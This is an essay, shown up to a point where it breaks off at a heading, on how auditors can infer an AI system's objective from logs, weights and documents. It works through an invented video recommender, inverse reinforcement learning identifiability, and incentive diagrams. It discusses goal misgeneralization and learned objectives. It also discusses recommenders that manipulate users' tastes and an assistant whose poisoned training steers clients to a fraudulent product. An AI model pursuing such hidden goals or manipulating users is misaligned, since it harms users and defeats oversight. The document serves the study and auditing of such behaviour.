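# Auditing an AI System's Objective from Records and Weights, Without Its Deployment Environment

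## What an auditor of objectives is asked to establish, and what the auditor is given

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against criteria that a law, a customer or the auditor sets in advance. In many audits, the criterion is an outcome the auditor can count, such as the share of women a hiring tool rejects. An audit of objectives examines the goal the system pursues and how it would gain from affecting people and other systems, which are harder to observe. Outside auditors often have to work from logs, documents or a copy of the model supplied by the company, and cannot experiment on the system while it runs among its users.

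Suppose a regulator has a year of logs from a video recommender. Each entry lists the videos offered to a viewer, the one the viewer picked and the minutes watched. Over the year, viewing time rose, and many viewers who had started with a mix of subjects ended up watching mostly one. The company says its recommender got better at finding what people like. Critics say it changed viewers' tastes, because some tastes keep people watching longer than others. The regulator has to decide which explanation is right.

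The case is invented but closely resembles a real one. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports the Commission's complaint that the "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the legal charge is that TikTok neither assessed these risks adequately (Article 34) nor took effective measures against them (Article 35). Because this charge concerns the company's diligence, the Commission could prove it without showing what goal the recommender has learned. The invented regulator has the harder task of establishing that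 goal.

### The parts of the case

The recommender's *deployment environment* is everything it interacts with in real use: the viewers, the creators who upload more of what people watch, and the other software on the platform. Its *policy* is the rule, here a trained model, that turns what the recommender observes (a viewer's history) into what it does (the next list of videos). Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. They describe the environment by P(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ follows action a in situation s. The company built π, but nobody built P, which here depends largely on human psychology.

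*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) partly specifies P. In its model, a viewer at time t has preferences uₜ, a list of numbers, and each video has a matching list of features xₜ. The value the viewer gets from a video is the dot product uₜ · xₜ. After each list of videos, the viewer's internal state changes in a way that depends on the previous state and the videos just shown. The logs contain the lists of videos and the viewer's choices but not uₜ, so the regulator has to infer the quantity that the company and its critics disagree about.

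A *reward* is the score that a system receives for an outcome, say the minutes watched. Over time the expected scores add up to

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The regulator has reason to care about γ. If it is close to zero, only the next choice matters and there is little to gain from cultivating a viewer. If it is close to one, a list that earns less tonight can pay for itself by producing someone who watches more next month.

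The *training objective* is the reward or loss that developers used to train the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that, around 2017, one of the objective functions for Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The *learned objective* is the goal that best explains what the trained system does, which may differ from the training objective. An *incentive* is an effect or a piece of information that would raise the system's score under its objective, whether or not the system has learned to pursue it. If a recommender is scored on minutes watched, and people with one strong interest watch more than people with several mild ones, the recommender has an incentive to narrow viewers' interests even if it has never done so.

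### Five kinds of claim

"Does it serve tastes or shape them?" sounds like a single question, but an answer to it bundles together claims that rest on different evidence. There are five kinds:

1. What the system did. *In one week in March it offered this viewer forty videos about dieting.*
2. What developers trained it to maximise. *They trained it on expected minutes watched over thirty days.*
3. What goal explains its behaviour now. *It steers viewers towards the subjects that hold people longest, even when they would sooner watch something else.*
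4. What its objective would reward it for doing. *Changing a viewer's taste would raise the score.*
5. What it would do in conditions the records do not contain. *If the platform opened to thirteen-year-olds, it would narrow their viewing faster than it narrows adults'.*

Claim 1 is mostly the easy one, but a log entry can differ from the event it records. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the transcript of an AI agent's run from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists. Similarly, the recommender's logs may count forty minutes as "watched" when the phone was playing in an empty room.

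The training objective (claim 2) is a historical fact, and code and documents can establish much of it. But it may include more than the formula in the code. A company that trains a recommender on next-day clicks may also retrain it every few weeks, adjust its settings and keep whichever version earns the most. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that this outer loop can push a system towards strategies that manipulate users over the long run, even when the code contains no long-run reward.

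A regulator who proves claim 2, what the company trained for, has not yet proved claim 3, what the recommender pursues. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this gap with a maze. Developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An agent later placed among blue doors and red objects may go for either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the developers specified the reward correctly.

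Claim 3 also has a stronger and a weaker reading. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise from an objective that the system represents internally and uses to choose between options. Every system has an objective of the first kind in a thin sense, since even a bottle cap behaves as if it aimed to keep water in. On their account, whether a system searches for high-scoring options depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. The term *learned objective*, as defined above, commits an auditor only to the weaker reading. Someone who says that the recommender "plans" to change its viewers is making the stronger claim and needs evidence about the inside of the model.

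Incentives (claim 4) are easy to confuse with learned goals, but a system may have an incentive that training never led it to exploit. It may also produce an effect that it has no incentive to produce. Carroll and colleagues note that even a myopic recommender, one that aims only at the viewer's current desires, can influence people in systematically undesirable ways. So even if the regulator proved that the recommender caused harm by narrowing people's tastes, the regulator still wouldn't know whether the objective rewarded the narrowing or the system pursued it.

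### What the auditor can hold

*Records* are logs, transcripts and sampled outputs of past behaviour. An auditor can count them, sort them and compare groups of viewers, but cannot add to them. They suit what Cen and Alur call a retrospective audit, an evaluation of how the system has behaved. But *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, a better match between recommendations and choices has at least three explanations: the system learned about the users, the users changed by themselves, or the system taught them to behave in the way its objective rewards. In all three cases, a year of the recommender's logs would show people increasingly picking what it offers them.

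*Weights* are the learned numbers that define a model, and anyone who has them can run the model on inputs they choose. The regulator could invent a viewing history, such as two weeks of cookery videos followed by one clip about dieting, and see what the model recommends next. This allows a prospective audit, which covers situations that have not yet arisen. An auditor with the weights can also inspect the model's internal signals while it runs, or train it further to bring out behaviour that ordinary inputs do not trigger.

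*Documents*, which here include training data and source code, are evidence of how the system was developed, and so are the natural evidence for its training objective. Cen and Alur are cautious about inferring more from them, because the same data can yield many different models, depending on the rest of the training pipeline, and so can the same training procedure. They also discuss the model's "skeleton", which is its architecture and the way its components fit together, without the learned weights. When the platform X released the skeleton of its recommender, readers could learn that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere, but not which posts a given user would see.

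*Live queries* are inputs the auditor sends to the system as it currently runs. The auditor sees the outputs, as any customer would, but chooses the inputs to be informative. On a platform, this is often a sock puppet audit, in which the auditor's software poses as a user. Like weights, queries let the auditor test situations beyond those that have already occurred. They also test the filters and other software the company has placed around the model, which the weights don't include.

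### Access to the model and access to the environment

The usual terms for an auditor's access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines *black-box* access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words or the activity of some of its artificial neurons. *White-box* access is full access to the system, including its weights, internal activations and gradients (which indicate how a small change would alter the output), and the ability to train it further. *De facto white-box* access is an intermediate arrangement that lets an auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it. *Outside-the-box* access covers material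 around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

The access terms here follow Casper and colleagues, but other papers define them differently, so readers of audit reports need to check which definitions are in use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call an investigator's access grey-box when it includes a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but nothing from inside the model. Casper and colleagues would class this as outside-the-box access only. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also count training data as part of white-box access, while Cen and Alur's definition usually excludes it.

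Black-box, grey-box and white-box access differ in how much of the model the auditor can reach. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) addresses the unresolved dispute over how much access auditors need. It starts with the model's output alone, then adds its raw scores, then its hidden layers one after another. It also varies the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. Changing these three variables never gives the auditor access to the people or systems that respond to the model. Outside-the-box access can include details of the deployment, but even a thorough description of the viewers gives the auditor only a document, not access to the viewers themselves.

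The omission matters because, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes, an AI system's safety and social impact also depend on its interactions with changing environments, infrastructure and users. A regulator who has every weight of the recommender can compute π(a | s) exactly for any viewer history s, and so knows what the recommender would offer anyone. How the viewer would respond depends on P(s′ | s, a), and the weights contain no information about P beyond whatever the model learned about viewers in training, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the action probabilities of the policy under audit, and they show that logs can still fail to determine how well it would perform. If the policy would take an action that never occurs in the logs, the auditor has no observation of what follows, and more logs of the same kind do not help.

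Sock puppets query the deployed recommender, which an auditor cannot do with a copy of the weights alone. But they also cannot show whether the feed changes viewers' tastes, because the auditor has scripted the viewer. A program that clicks on every dieting video will show how the feed reacts to those clicks, but it has no tastes for the feed to change.

A party can also have access to the environment without access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the customers' histories, the documents the assistant consulted and its transaction records, and it can replay inputs through the components it controls. The model's provider has the weights and the training data. An outside regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm chooses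 to pass on. Neither the provider nor the firm could do the other's part of the investigation alone. The provider traces the steering to poisoned training examples, and the firm shows that the safeguards on transactions ran as configured.

### Observing and intervening

Observing a system means recording what happens as it runs normally, while intervening means overriding whatever normally determines some part of it and seeing what follows. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where x was observed, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone intervenes to make x occur. His example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Past sales data do not contain the answer, because customers may have behaved differently for other reasons when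 the price was high.

A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that viewers watch for over an hour in 56% of the sessions in which the recommender offers sad videos and in 24% of the others, with half of all sessions in each group. One possible explanation is that the recommender picks sad videos at random and they make people stay. Another is that half of all sessions come from people who are already in low spirits, who stay over an hour 60% of the time whatever they see, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. If the recommender offers sad videos in 90% of the low-spirited sessions and 10% of the rest, the result is again 56% and 24%. Removing the sad videos would cut the share of long sessions from 40% to 24% under the first explanation, but leave it at 40% under the second. If the logs contain only videos and viewing times, they would be identical under both explanations.

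If the logs had included each viewer's mood, the regulator could have computed the long-session rate separately for each mood and then averaged the results, weighting each mood by how common it is. In the second world this gives the correct answer, 40% for both kinds of feed. But the method assumes that mood is the only thing that influences both what the recommender offers and how long people stay, and Pearl notes of this same pattern that the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that in almost all causal systems, observational data are not enough to determine the effects of interventions unless the analyst adds assumptions about how the system works.

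Whether data carry information about an intervention depends on how they were generated, not on who reads them. If the company randomly assigned some viewers a varied feed during the year, the logs of that experiment carry such information even though the regulator did not intervene. This is one reason to ask a company for its experiment records separately from its ordinary logs.

The distinction matters little for claims 1 and 2, which concern what has already happened, but it can be decisive for claim 3, the learned objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment close to the red-door thought experiment, using the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. An observer with unlimited recordings of those runs could not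 have told "get the coin" from "go right". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. The agent might still have been heading for the wall there, and the researchers ran further experiments before they settled on "go right".

They could do this because they controlled both the agent and the game. The recommender's auditor has the weights and so controls only the model. The auditor can give the model any viewer history, which amounts to an intervention on what the recommender observes and may distinguish some candidate goals from others. But the auditor cannot choose what real people see and then observe what they come to like.

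Claim 4, about incentives, concerns the second kind of intervention. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a content recommender as a diagram with three variables: the posts it shows, the user's opinion, and clicks. Arrows run from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and from posts directly to clicks. The recommender can gain by changing opinions only if the first two arrows both exist. Each arrow represents what would happen under an intervention on people, so an auditor cannot establish the arrows from the weights, and can establish them from ordinary logs only with assumptions of the kind just described.

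Claim 5 concerns an intervention the company has not made, which is opening the platform to thirteen-year-olds. The regulator can use the weights to find out what the recommender would offer a new thirteen-year-old on the first evening, if someone can specify the history the model would receive for that child. By the second evening, that history would also include the child's reaction to the first evening's recommendations, which the regulator can't get from the weights.

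## Theory: what recorded behaviour can say about a system's reward

Suppose the company tells the regulator that its recommender has a single objective, the minutes each viewer watches over thirty days, and the regulator wants to check this against the logs it holds. This is a problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Much of the field's work aims to let machines learn from skilled people, so researchers call the observed party the *expert* or the *demonstrator*. In an audit, the "expert" is the system under examination.

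In 2000, Ng and Russell published one of the earliest machine-learning treatments of how to infer a reward from behaviour. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell considered a finite set of situations and actions, with a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and worked out every reward under which that policy is optimal. Many rewards generally qualify, so they added a rule that selects the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. The observed behaviour does not show that the selected reward is the right one.

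### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward that pays the same for everything fits any behaviour, since under it no policy does better than another. Behaviour doesn't reveal the units of a reward either, because doubling every payment leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a less obvious family. Let F(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′, and let Υ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The altered reward

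F̃(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, s′) + γΥ(s′) − Υ(s)

has the same optimal policies as F in every environment. This change is called *potential-based shaping*. It makes no difference because the additions cancel along any sequence of events. Whatever one step adds for arriving in a situation, the next step takes away for leaving it, after discounting. All that remains is −Υ for the starting situation, which no action can alter.

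In the recommender, let γ be 0.9 per evening, and let Υ be 10 for a viewer who watches mostly one subject and 0 for a viewer with mixed tastes. The altered reward adds 9 points on the evening a viewer's taste narrows and subtracts 1 point on every later evening it stays narrow. After discounting, the deductions come to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. The best policies under the altered reward are the same as under minutes watched alone, so the change makes no difference to viewers, and an auditor could not use a log of optimal behaviour to tell the two rewards apart. Yet someone who found this formula in the company's code might well conclude that the company rewards its recommender for narrowing people's tastes.

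In a single, fixed environment still more rewards fit, and here the differences can matter. Cao and colleagues describe the full set for an agent that also receives a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for varying its choices. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If its policy is π, the rewards that explain it are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

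where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next. The function v gives the total that the agent can expect from each situation onwards, and it can be any function at all: whichever v one picks, the formula returns a reward under which π is optimal.

With 1,000 kinds of viewer and 20 possible lists of videos, a reward consists of 20,000 numbers, but the policy supplies only 19,000, because it gives 19 independent probabilities for each kind of viewer. The missing 1,000 are the values v(s), which measure how much the recommender stands to gain, from then on, from having a viewer of each kind. The critics' charge is about these values. If the recommender favours dieting videos, the reason may be that they bring a high reward tonight or that they produce viewers who bring more reward next month, and either reason can produce the same policy.

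### What would narrow the answer down

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, after seeing the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The shaping example shows why a second discount factor helps. If the company keeps the bonus of 9 and the nightly deduction of 1 but retrains the recommender with γ at 0.5, the later deductions total only 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so narrowing a viewer's taste brings a net gain of 8 points. Two rewards that led to the same behaviour at 0.9 can lead to different behaviour at 0.5, and an observer can use the logs to tell which one the recommender is pursuing.

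The proof requires the observer to know γ, λ and P, the rule by which the environment responds. P is easy to learn from a long enough record of an agent that varies its choices, because the agent tries every action in every situation, provided it can get from any situation to any other. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked list doesn't try the alternatives, which makes P harder to learn from its record.

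An observer who can also choose the environments needs relatively few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a method for determining a reward over d situations to accuracy ε by watching the agent in different environments. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), so for most useful values of ε, going from a thousand situations to a million would roughly double it or increase it by less. But the regulator cannot put the recommender in front of a public with different psychology. The nearest substitute is records from a company that has run the same recommender in several countries. The regulator would still have to show that the reward was the same in each country, and would have to know how viewers there respond.

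### Goals and errors

The results so far assume that the system is competent enough to maximise its reward, either perfectly or with a known kind of randomness. Suppose the recommender keeps offering dieting videos that viewers abandon after ten seconds. Its objective may be something other than minutes watched, or it may be bad at maximising minutes watched, an explanation that a company under investigation has good reason to prefer.

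Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never decide between such explanations. They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy. The planner could be perfectly maximising a reward given for exactly the observed actions, perfectly minimising the negative of that reward, or ignoring rewards and producing the policy regardless. All three agents would leave the same logs, however long the regulator watched.

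Armstrong and Mindermann's main point is that preferring the simplest split doesn't rule out the odd ones, because they are about as simple as an explanation can get. Any split that reproduces the policy has to contain the information in the policy, and the odd ones add only a line or two to it. A realistic split, with a sensible goal and a particular set of blind spots, may take longer to write down. They conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions about how the agent errs, which no amount of behaviour can supply.

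The usual response is to make an explicit assumption about how the agent errs. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists several in current use. Some methods assume the agent is optimal. Others assume that it chooses better actions with higher probability, according to a fixed formula, or that it falls short of the optimum by no more than a known amount. The paper adds that these methods aim to recover different rewards from the same policy. Making an assumption therefore solves the practical problem but leaves the theoretical one, because any finding about the goal holds only if the assumption about errors does.

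A second response to the argument works better for AI systems than for people. The argument covers only behaviour, but an auditor may also have evidence of how a system makes its choices, such as its training code or weights. That evidence can make it very implausible that the system's planner deliberately does its worst. It is less useful against the company's excuse, because a system trained on minutes watched can still end up with a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

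I think auditors should ask for a margin of error with any declared objective. If a company says only that its system maximises minutes watched, and may call every deviation a mistake, its claim is compatible with any behaviour. Evidence could contradict the claim if the company also said that the system gets within 5% of the best possible total.

### What records can decide

To test even the stricter claim, the regulator must know the best possible total, which depends on actions the recommender may never have taken. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) works out what an auditor can infer from existing records when it cannot collect more. In the paper's model, a process runs for a fixed number of steps, and the auditor has two sets of logs. One comes from the system under examination, whose policy is deterministic. The other comes from a different policy in the same environment,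 ideally one that tried a wider range of actions. Logs from earlier versions of the recommender and from the company's past experiments could serve as the second set.

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the system's policy earns as much as any policy could. (An older definition also required the system to choose well in situations it never reaches, which no log could confirm.) To decide whether a reward belongs in the set, the auditor must compare what the system earned with what the alternatives would have earned. If neither set of logs contains a certain action in a certain situation, the auditor has no data on what follows it. Two environments could then agree on everything in the logs but differ in what follows that action, and their feasible sets could differ as a result. Lazzati and colleagues prove that under such partial coverage nobody can learn the set,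 even from infinitely many logs of the same kind.

Two other sets can be learned. Both are defined over all the environments that match the logs wherever the logs have data, and that can behave in any way elsewhere. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the system's policy optimal in every such environment, and the *super-feasible set* contains those that make it optimal in at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and the paper proves that no tighter pair of bounds can be learned from the same data. When the logs cover every action in every situation, the three sets are the same.

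This gives an auditor three possible verdicts on a declared objective:

- *Compatible*: the objective is in the sub-feasible set, so the system's behaviour is optimal for it whatever the untried actions would have done.
- *Refuted*: the objective is outside the super-feasible set, so no environment that fits the logs would make the behaviour optimal.
- *Undecided*: the objective lies between the two, and the answer depends on something the logs do not contain.

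A small example produces all three. A system always takes action a, which leads to outcome G. The logs of an earlier version show that action c leads to outcome K. Neither version tried action b, which leads to either X or Y.

| Declared objective | a earns | b would earn | c earns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 1, everything else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Compatible |
| G = 1, K = 3, everything else 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Refuted, if the system is optimal |
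| G = 1, K = 0, X = 2, Y = 0 | 1 | 2 or 0 | 0 | Undecided |

Under the first objective, a is the best choice wherever b leads. The second objective fails because the auditor knows that c would have earned three times as much. Under the third, a is the right choice if b leads to Y, but not if b leads to X. If b leads to X with probability q, the expected reward of b is 2q, so a is the better choice as long as q is below one half. Another million logs of the system taking a would provide no information about q, but a modest number of trials of b could show whether it is below one half.

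The second verdict depends on the earlier version's logs. Without them the auditor wouldn't know where c leads. If the auditor couldn't rule out that c leads to an outcome worth nothing, the second objective would be undecided too.

### Why "compatible" does not mean "true"

For any log of a deterministic system, one can define a reward that is 0 for the action the system took in each situation and −1 for every other action. The system then scores 0, the highest possible score. Lazzati and colleagues mention this reward in a footnote to show that at least one reward always fits. A company could therefore write such an objective for any product, including one that harms its users, and it would pass an audit that only checks whether the objective fits the log.

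A compatible verdict is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is stronger if the company declared the objective before anyone collected the logs, and if the same logs are incompatible with the obvious alternatives. The regulator should test the objective critics suspect as well as the one the company declared. If "minutes watched tonight" and "minutes watched over thirty days" are both compatible with the logs, the logs do not distinguish the innocent explanation from the worrying one.

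### The test on real data

Real logs are finite, so the auditor also has to estimate how the environment responds to the actions that do appear. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, PIRLO, puts a margin of error around each estimate. For each logged situation, it calculates the lowest and highest totals that each action could bring, given the margins and the gaps in the logs. If the logged action's lowest total is at least as high as every alternative's highest, the algorithm accepts the reward as compatible. If some alternative's lowest total exceeds the logged action's highest, it rejects the reward. Otherwise, it leaves the reward undecided. With few logs, the margins are wide and most rewards end up undecided, which is better than a wrong verdict. The paper's bound on the amount of data needed for its guarantee grows with the sixth power of the number of steps.

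The paper's "reward sanity check" applies this test to three possible rewards for ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. It tested each driver separately, but used the pooled trips of all ten to learn how the traffic responds. The first reward, much like the 0 and −1 reward above, rewarded whatever the driver did, and the test found it compatible with all ten drivers' behaviour. The second was a plausible account of sensible driving that penalised an occupied right lane, a car directly ahead and changing lanes. The test left it undecided for six drivers and refuted it for four. The third was the second with its signs reversed, and the test refuted it for all ten.

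I find the first two results sobering. The only reward that passed cleanly carries no information, and the reward a person might propose passed for nobody. But the test did reject a wrong objective every time, so records seem more useful for ruling objectives out than for confirming them.

Some of the refutations may also reflect how the researchers described the traffic. They reduced 25 measurements to five simple ones, which left 80 possible situations and made the drivers look more erratic than they were. They also removed some awkward samples. If they had kept them, even the uninformative reward would not have counted as compatible. Similarly, if a recommender has access to the time of day but its logs omit it, sensible choices may look like mistakes to an auditor.

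### Logs from the system alone

The auditor often has no second set of logs. Lazzati and colleagues call the result for this case "a bitter lesson": if the only data come from a deterministic system, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the logged action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same situation.

The records don't show where an untried action leads, so it might lead to exactly the same place as the logged one. If it does, the two actions have the same future, and the logged action is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high. A reward in the sub-feasible set must make the logged action optimal in every possible case, including this one, so it must meet this condition.

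This rules out a compatible verdict for any objective under which the system gives up something now to gain more later. Suppose the company admits that its recommender sometimes offers a list that gets fewer minutes of viewing tonight because it keeps the viewer subscribed for longer. Logs from that recommender alone could never confirm the admission, even if it were true. Long-term objectives are the ones that make changing people's tastes worthwhile, so the regulator can't use the logs alone to confirm the objectives that matter most.

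The restriction can loosen if the auditor knows what follows an alternative action and this differs from what follows the logged one. The sub-feasible set then contains reward functions under which the alternative gives a higher immediate reward. Logs of a retired version that behaved differently are therefore more useful to a regulator than another year of logs from the current version. Randomised experiments that the company ran for its own purposes would help in the same way.

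### Allowing for mistakes

With enough data and full coverage, a strict test would also refute almost every honest declaration, because no large trained system is exactly optimal for anything. Work from 2025 and 2026 instead measures how close a system's behaviour is to optimal for the declared objective.

The 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues scores a reward by the gap between the best total any policy could earn under it and the total the system did earn. A gap of zero puts the reward in the feasible set. (Tests of pricing algorithms use a closely related gap, called regret.) In the paper's example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at 0. Another differs only in valuing the muffin at 0. The strict test, which requires a gap of zero, rejects both, although the first is nearly right. Their gaps of 0.01 and 1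 fit common sense much better. But swapping the cake's and soup's values in the first reward would also give a gap of 0.01, because the choice of a muffin doesn't show which of the other two the person would prefer.

The measure also allows a declared margin of error. The auditor states a range for how far the system falls short of the optimum, and the score becomes the distance between the actual gap and that range. In the example with actions a, b and c, the first objective has a gap of 0 and the second a gap of 2. The second objective would still fail if the company had declared that its system comes within 1 point of the optimum, but would pass with a declared margin of 2. The margin has to be in the units of the declared objective, or the company could shrink any gap by rescaling the reward.

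Allowing for mistakes does not remove the problem of untried actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even infinite records may fail to determine the gap, because the best possible total depends on those actions. An auditor can still compute a best case and a worst case for the gap. For the third objective, the gap is 0 if b leads to Y and 1 if b leads to X. A declared margin of 1 covers both, so the objective moves from undecided to compatible without any new data. A margin also softens the bitter lesson, since it allows some rewards under which the logged action earns less immediately than an alternative. However, the test then also accepts objectives that fit the behaviour less well.

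The number of possible situations is another obstacle. The same paper proves that learning the feasible set can require observing the system at least once in every possible situation, even in simplified environments where ordinary reinforcement learning works well. A recommender that conditions on viewing histories has far too many situations for this. An auditor who can explore the environment can avoid the problem by checking one declared reward at a time against a margin. For an auditor who has only records, the paper's method still works only when the situations are few enough to list.

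Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that anyone in the data performs well. They take several imperfect demonstrators who share a goal and set a maximum for how far each one falls short of optimal performance. They then rule out every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed its maximum, and the answer is the set of rewards that remain. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They prove that if the demonstrators' combined behaviour provides broad enough coverage, the remaining rewards come close to those that fit an optimal demonstrator, even though none is in the data.

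They tested this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew a single shortcut. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly best route fell short of the route that reward ranked highest. The average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers trained a small language model to score answers. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

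An auditor could treat successive versions of a product as the demonstrators. Suppose the earlier version in the example always took c, and the company says that both versions pursued the same objective and came within 1 point of the best score. An objective with G = 1 and K = −1 fits the current version perfectly, but the earlier version falls short by 2 under it, so the auditor can reject that objective. This only works if the company kept the same objective across versions, which the auditor would have to check in the company's documents.

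The method has two weaknesses for auditing. The theory assumes that the auditor knows how the environment responds to every action. When Kim and colleagues adapt the method to large problems with only recorded data, they enforce the relevant condition only where data exist, and they suggest an optional penalty on rewards that make untried actions look attractive. That penalty is sensible for training a well-behaved system, but in an audit it would favour the first objective over the third simply because nobody tried b.

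The second weakness is that the method depends on the value chosen for the maximum shortfall. If it is too small, the method can reject the true reward, and if it is too large, almost any reward passes. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who do not know the value can tune it, starting with a large one and lowering it while they watch performance. A regulator cannot do this without a performance score. If the company supplies the value along with the objective, it also decides how strict the test is, so the regulator needs separate evidence of how close the system comes to its best possible score.

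## Theory: what records say about incentives and about behaviour in new conditions

Gaps in the logs matter less for claim 4, which concerns incentives. Whether changing a viewer's taste would raise the recommender's score depends on what the company scores and how the recommender's choices affect that score. The company's documents describe the scoring, and an auditor can use a diagram to work out much of how the choices affect it.

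### Incentives on a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. One variable is the decision, one or more are utilities, which add up to the score, and the others describe the environment. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the decision-maker knows that variable's value when choosing. Researchers still use the notation, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which formalises the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

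The recommender's diagram has one decision, the list of videos it offers tonight, and these arrows:

- taste now → viewing history → list
- taste now → minutes tonight ← list
- taste now → taste next month ← list
- taste next month → minutes next month

The score is the minutes watched tonight plus those watched next month. Everitt and colleagues prove that each of four concepts can be tested from the diagram alone. In the table, a "useless" observation is one that adds no information about the score beyond the recommender's other observations.

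| Concept | Question about a variable | Test | Variables that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Does having this information before the decision raise the score? | The decision does not affect it, and with an arrow from it to the decision (added if missing), it is not a useless observation | Taste now, viewing history |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to it? | Arrows lead from it to the decision, leaving out useless observations | Taste now, viewing history |
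| Value of control | Would the power to set it raise the score? | Arrows lead from it to the score, leaving out useless observations | Both tastes, viewing history, minutes |
| Instrumental control incentive | Is changing it through the decision a means to a higher score? | Arrows lead from the decision, through it, to the score | Taste next month, minutes |

The recommender might score higher if viewers arrived with different tastes, so their current taste has value of control. But tonight's list cannot change the taste a viewer already has, so there is no instrumental control incentive on current taste. The list can change next month's taste, which affects the score, and critics worry about the instrumental control incentive this creates.

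The response incentive is harmless here, since a recommender is supposed to react to taste. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where it is not. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects grades, and gender has no effect on grades. The model never receives an applicant's race, and knowing it would not improve the predictions because the school already carries the relevant information. Yet every optimal policy would treat some applicants differently if their race were different, because they would have gone to a different school. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive. An auditor who knew how race, school and grades were related could work this out from the objective and the list of inputs, without seeing any predictions.

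### What documents can settle

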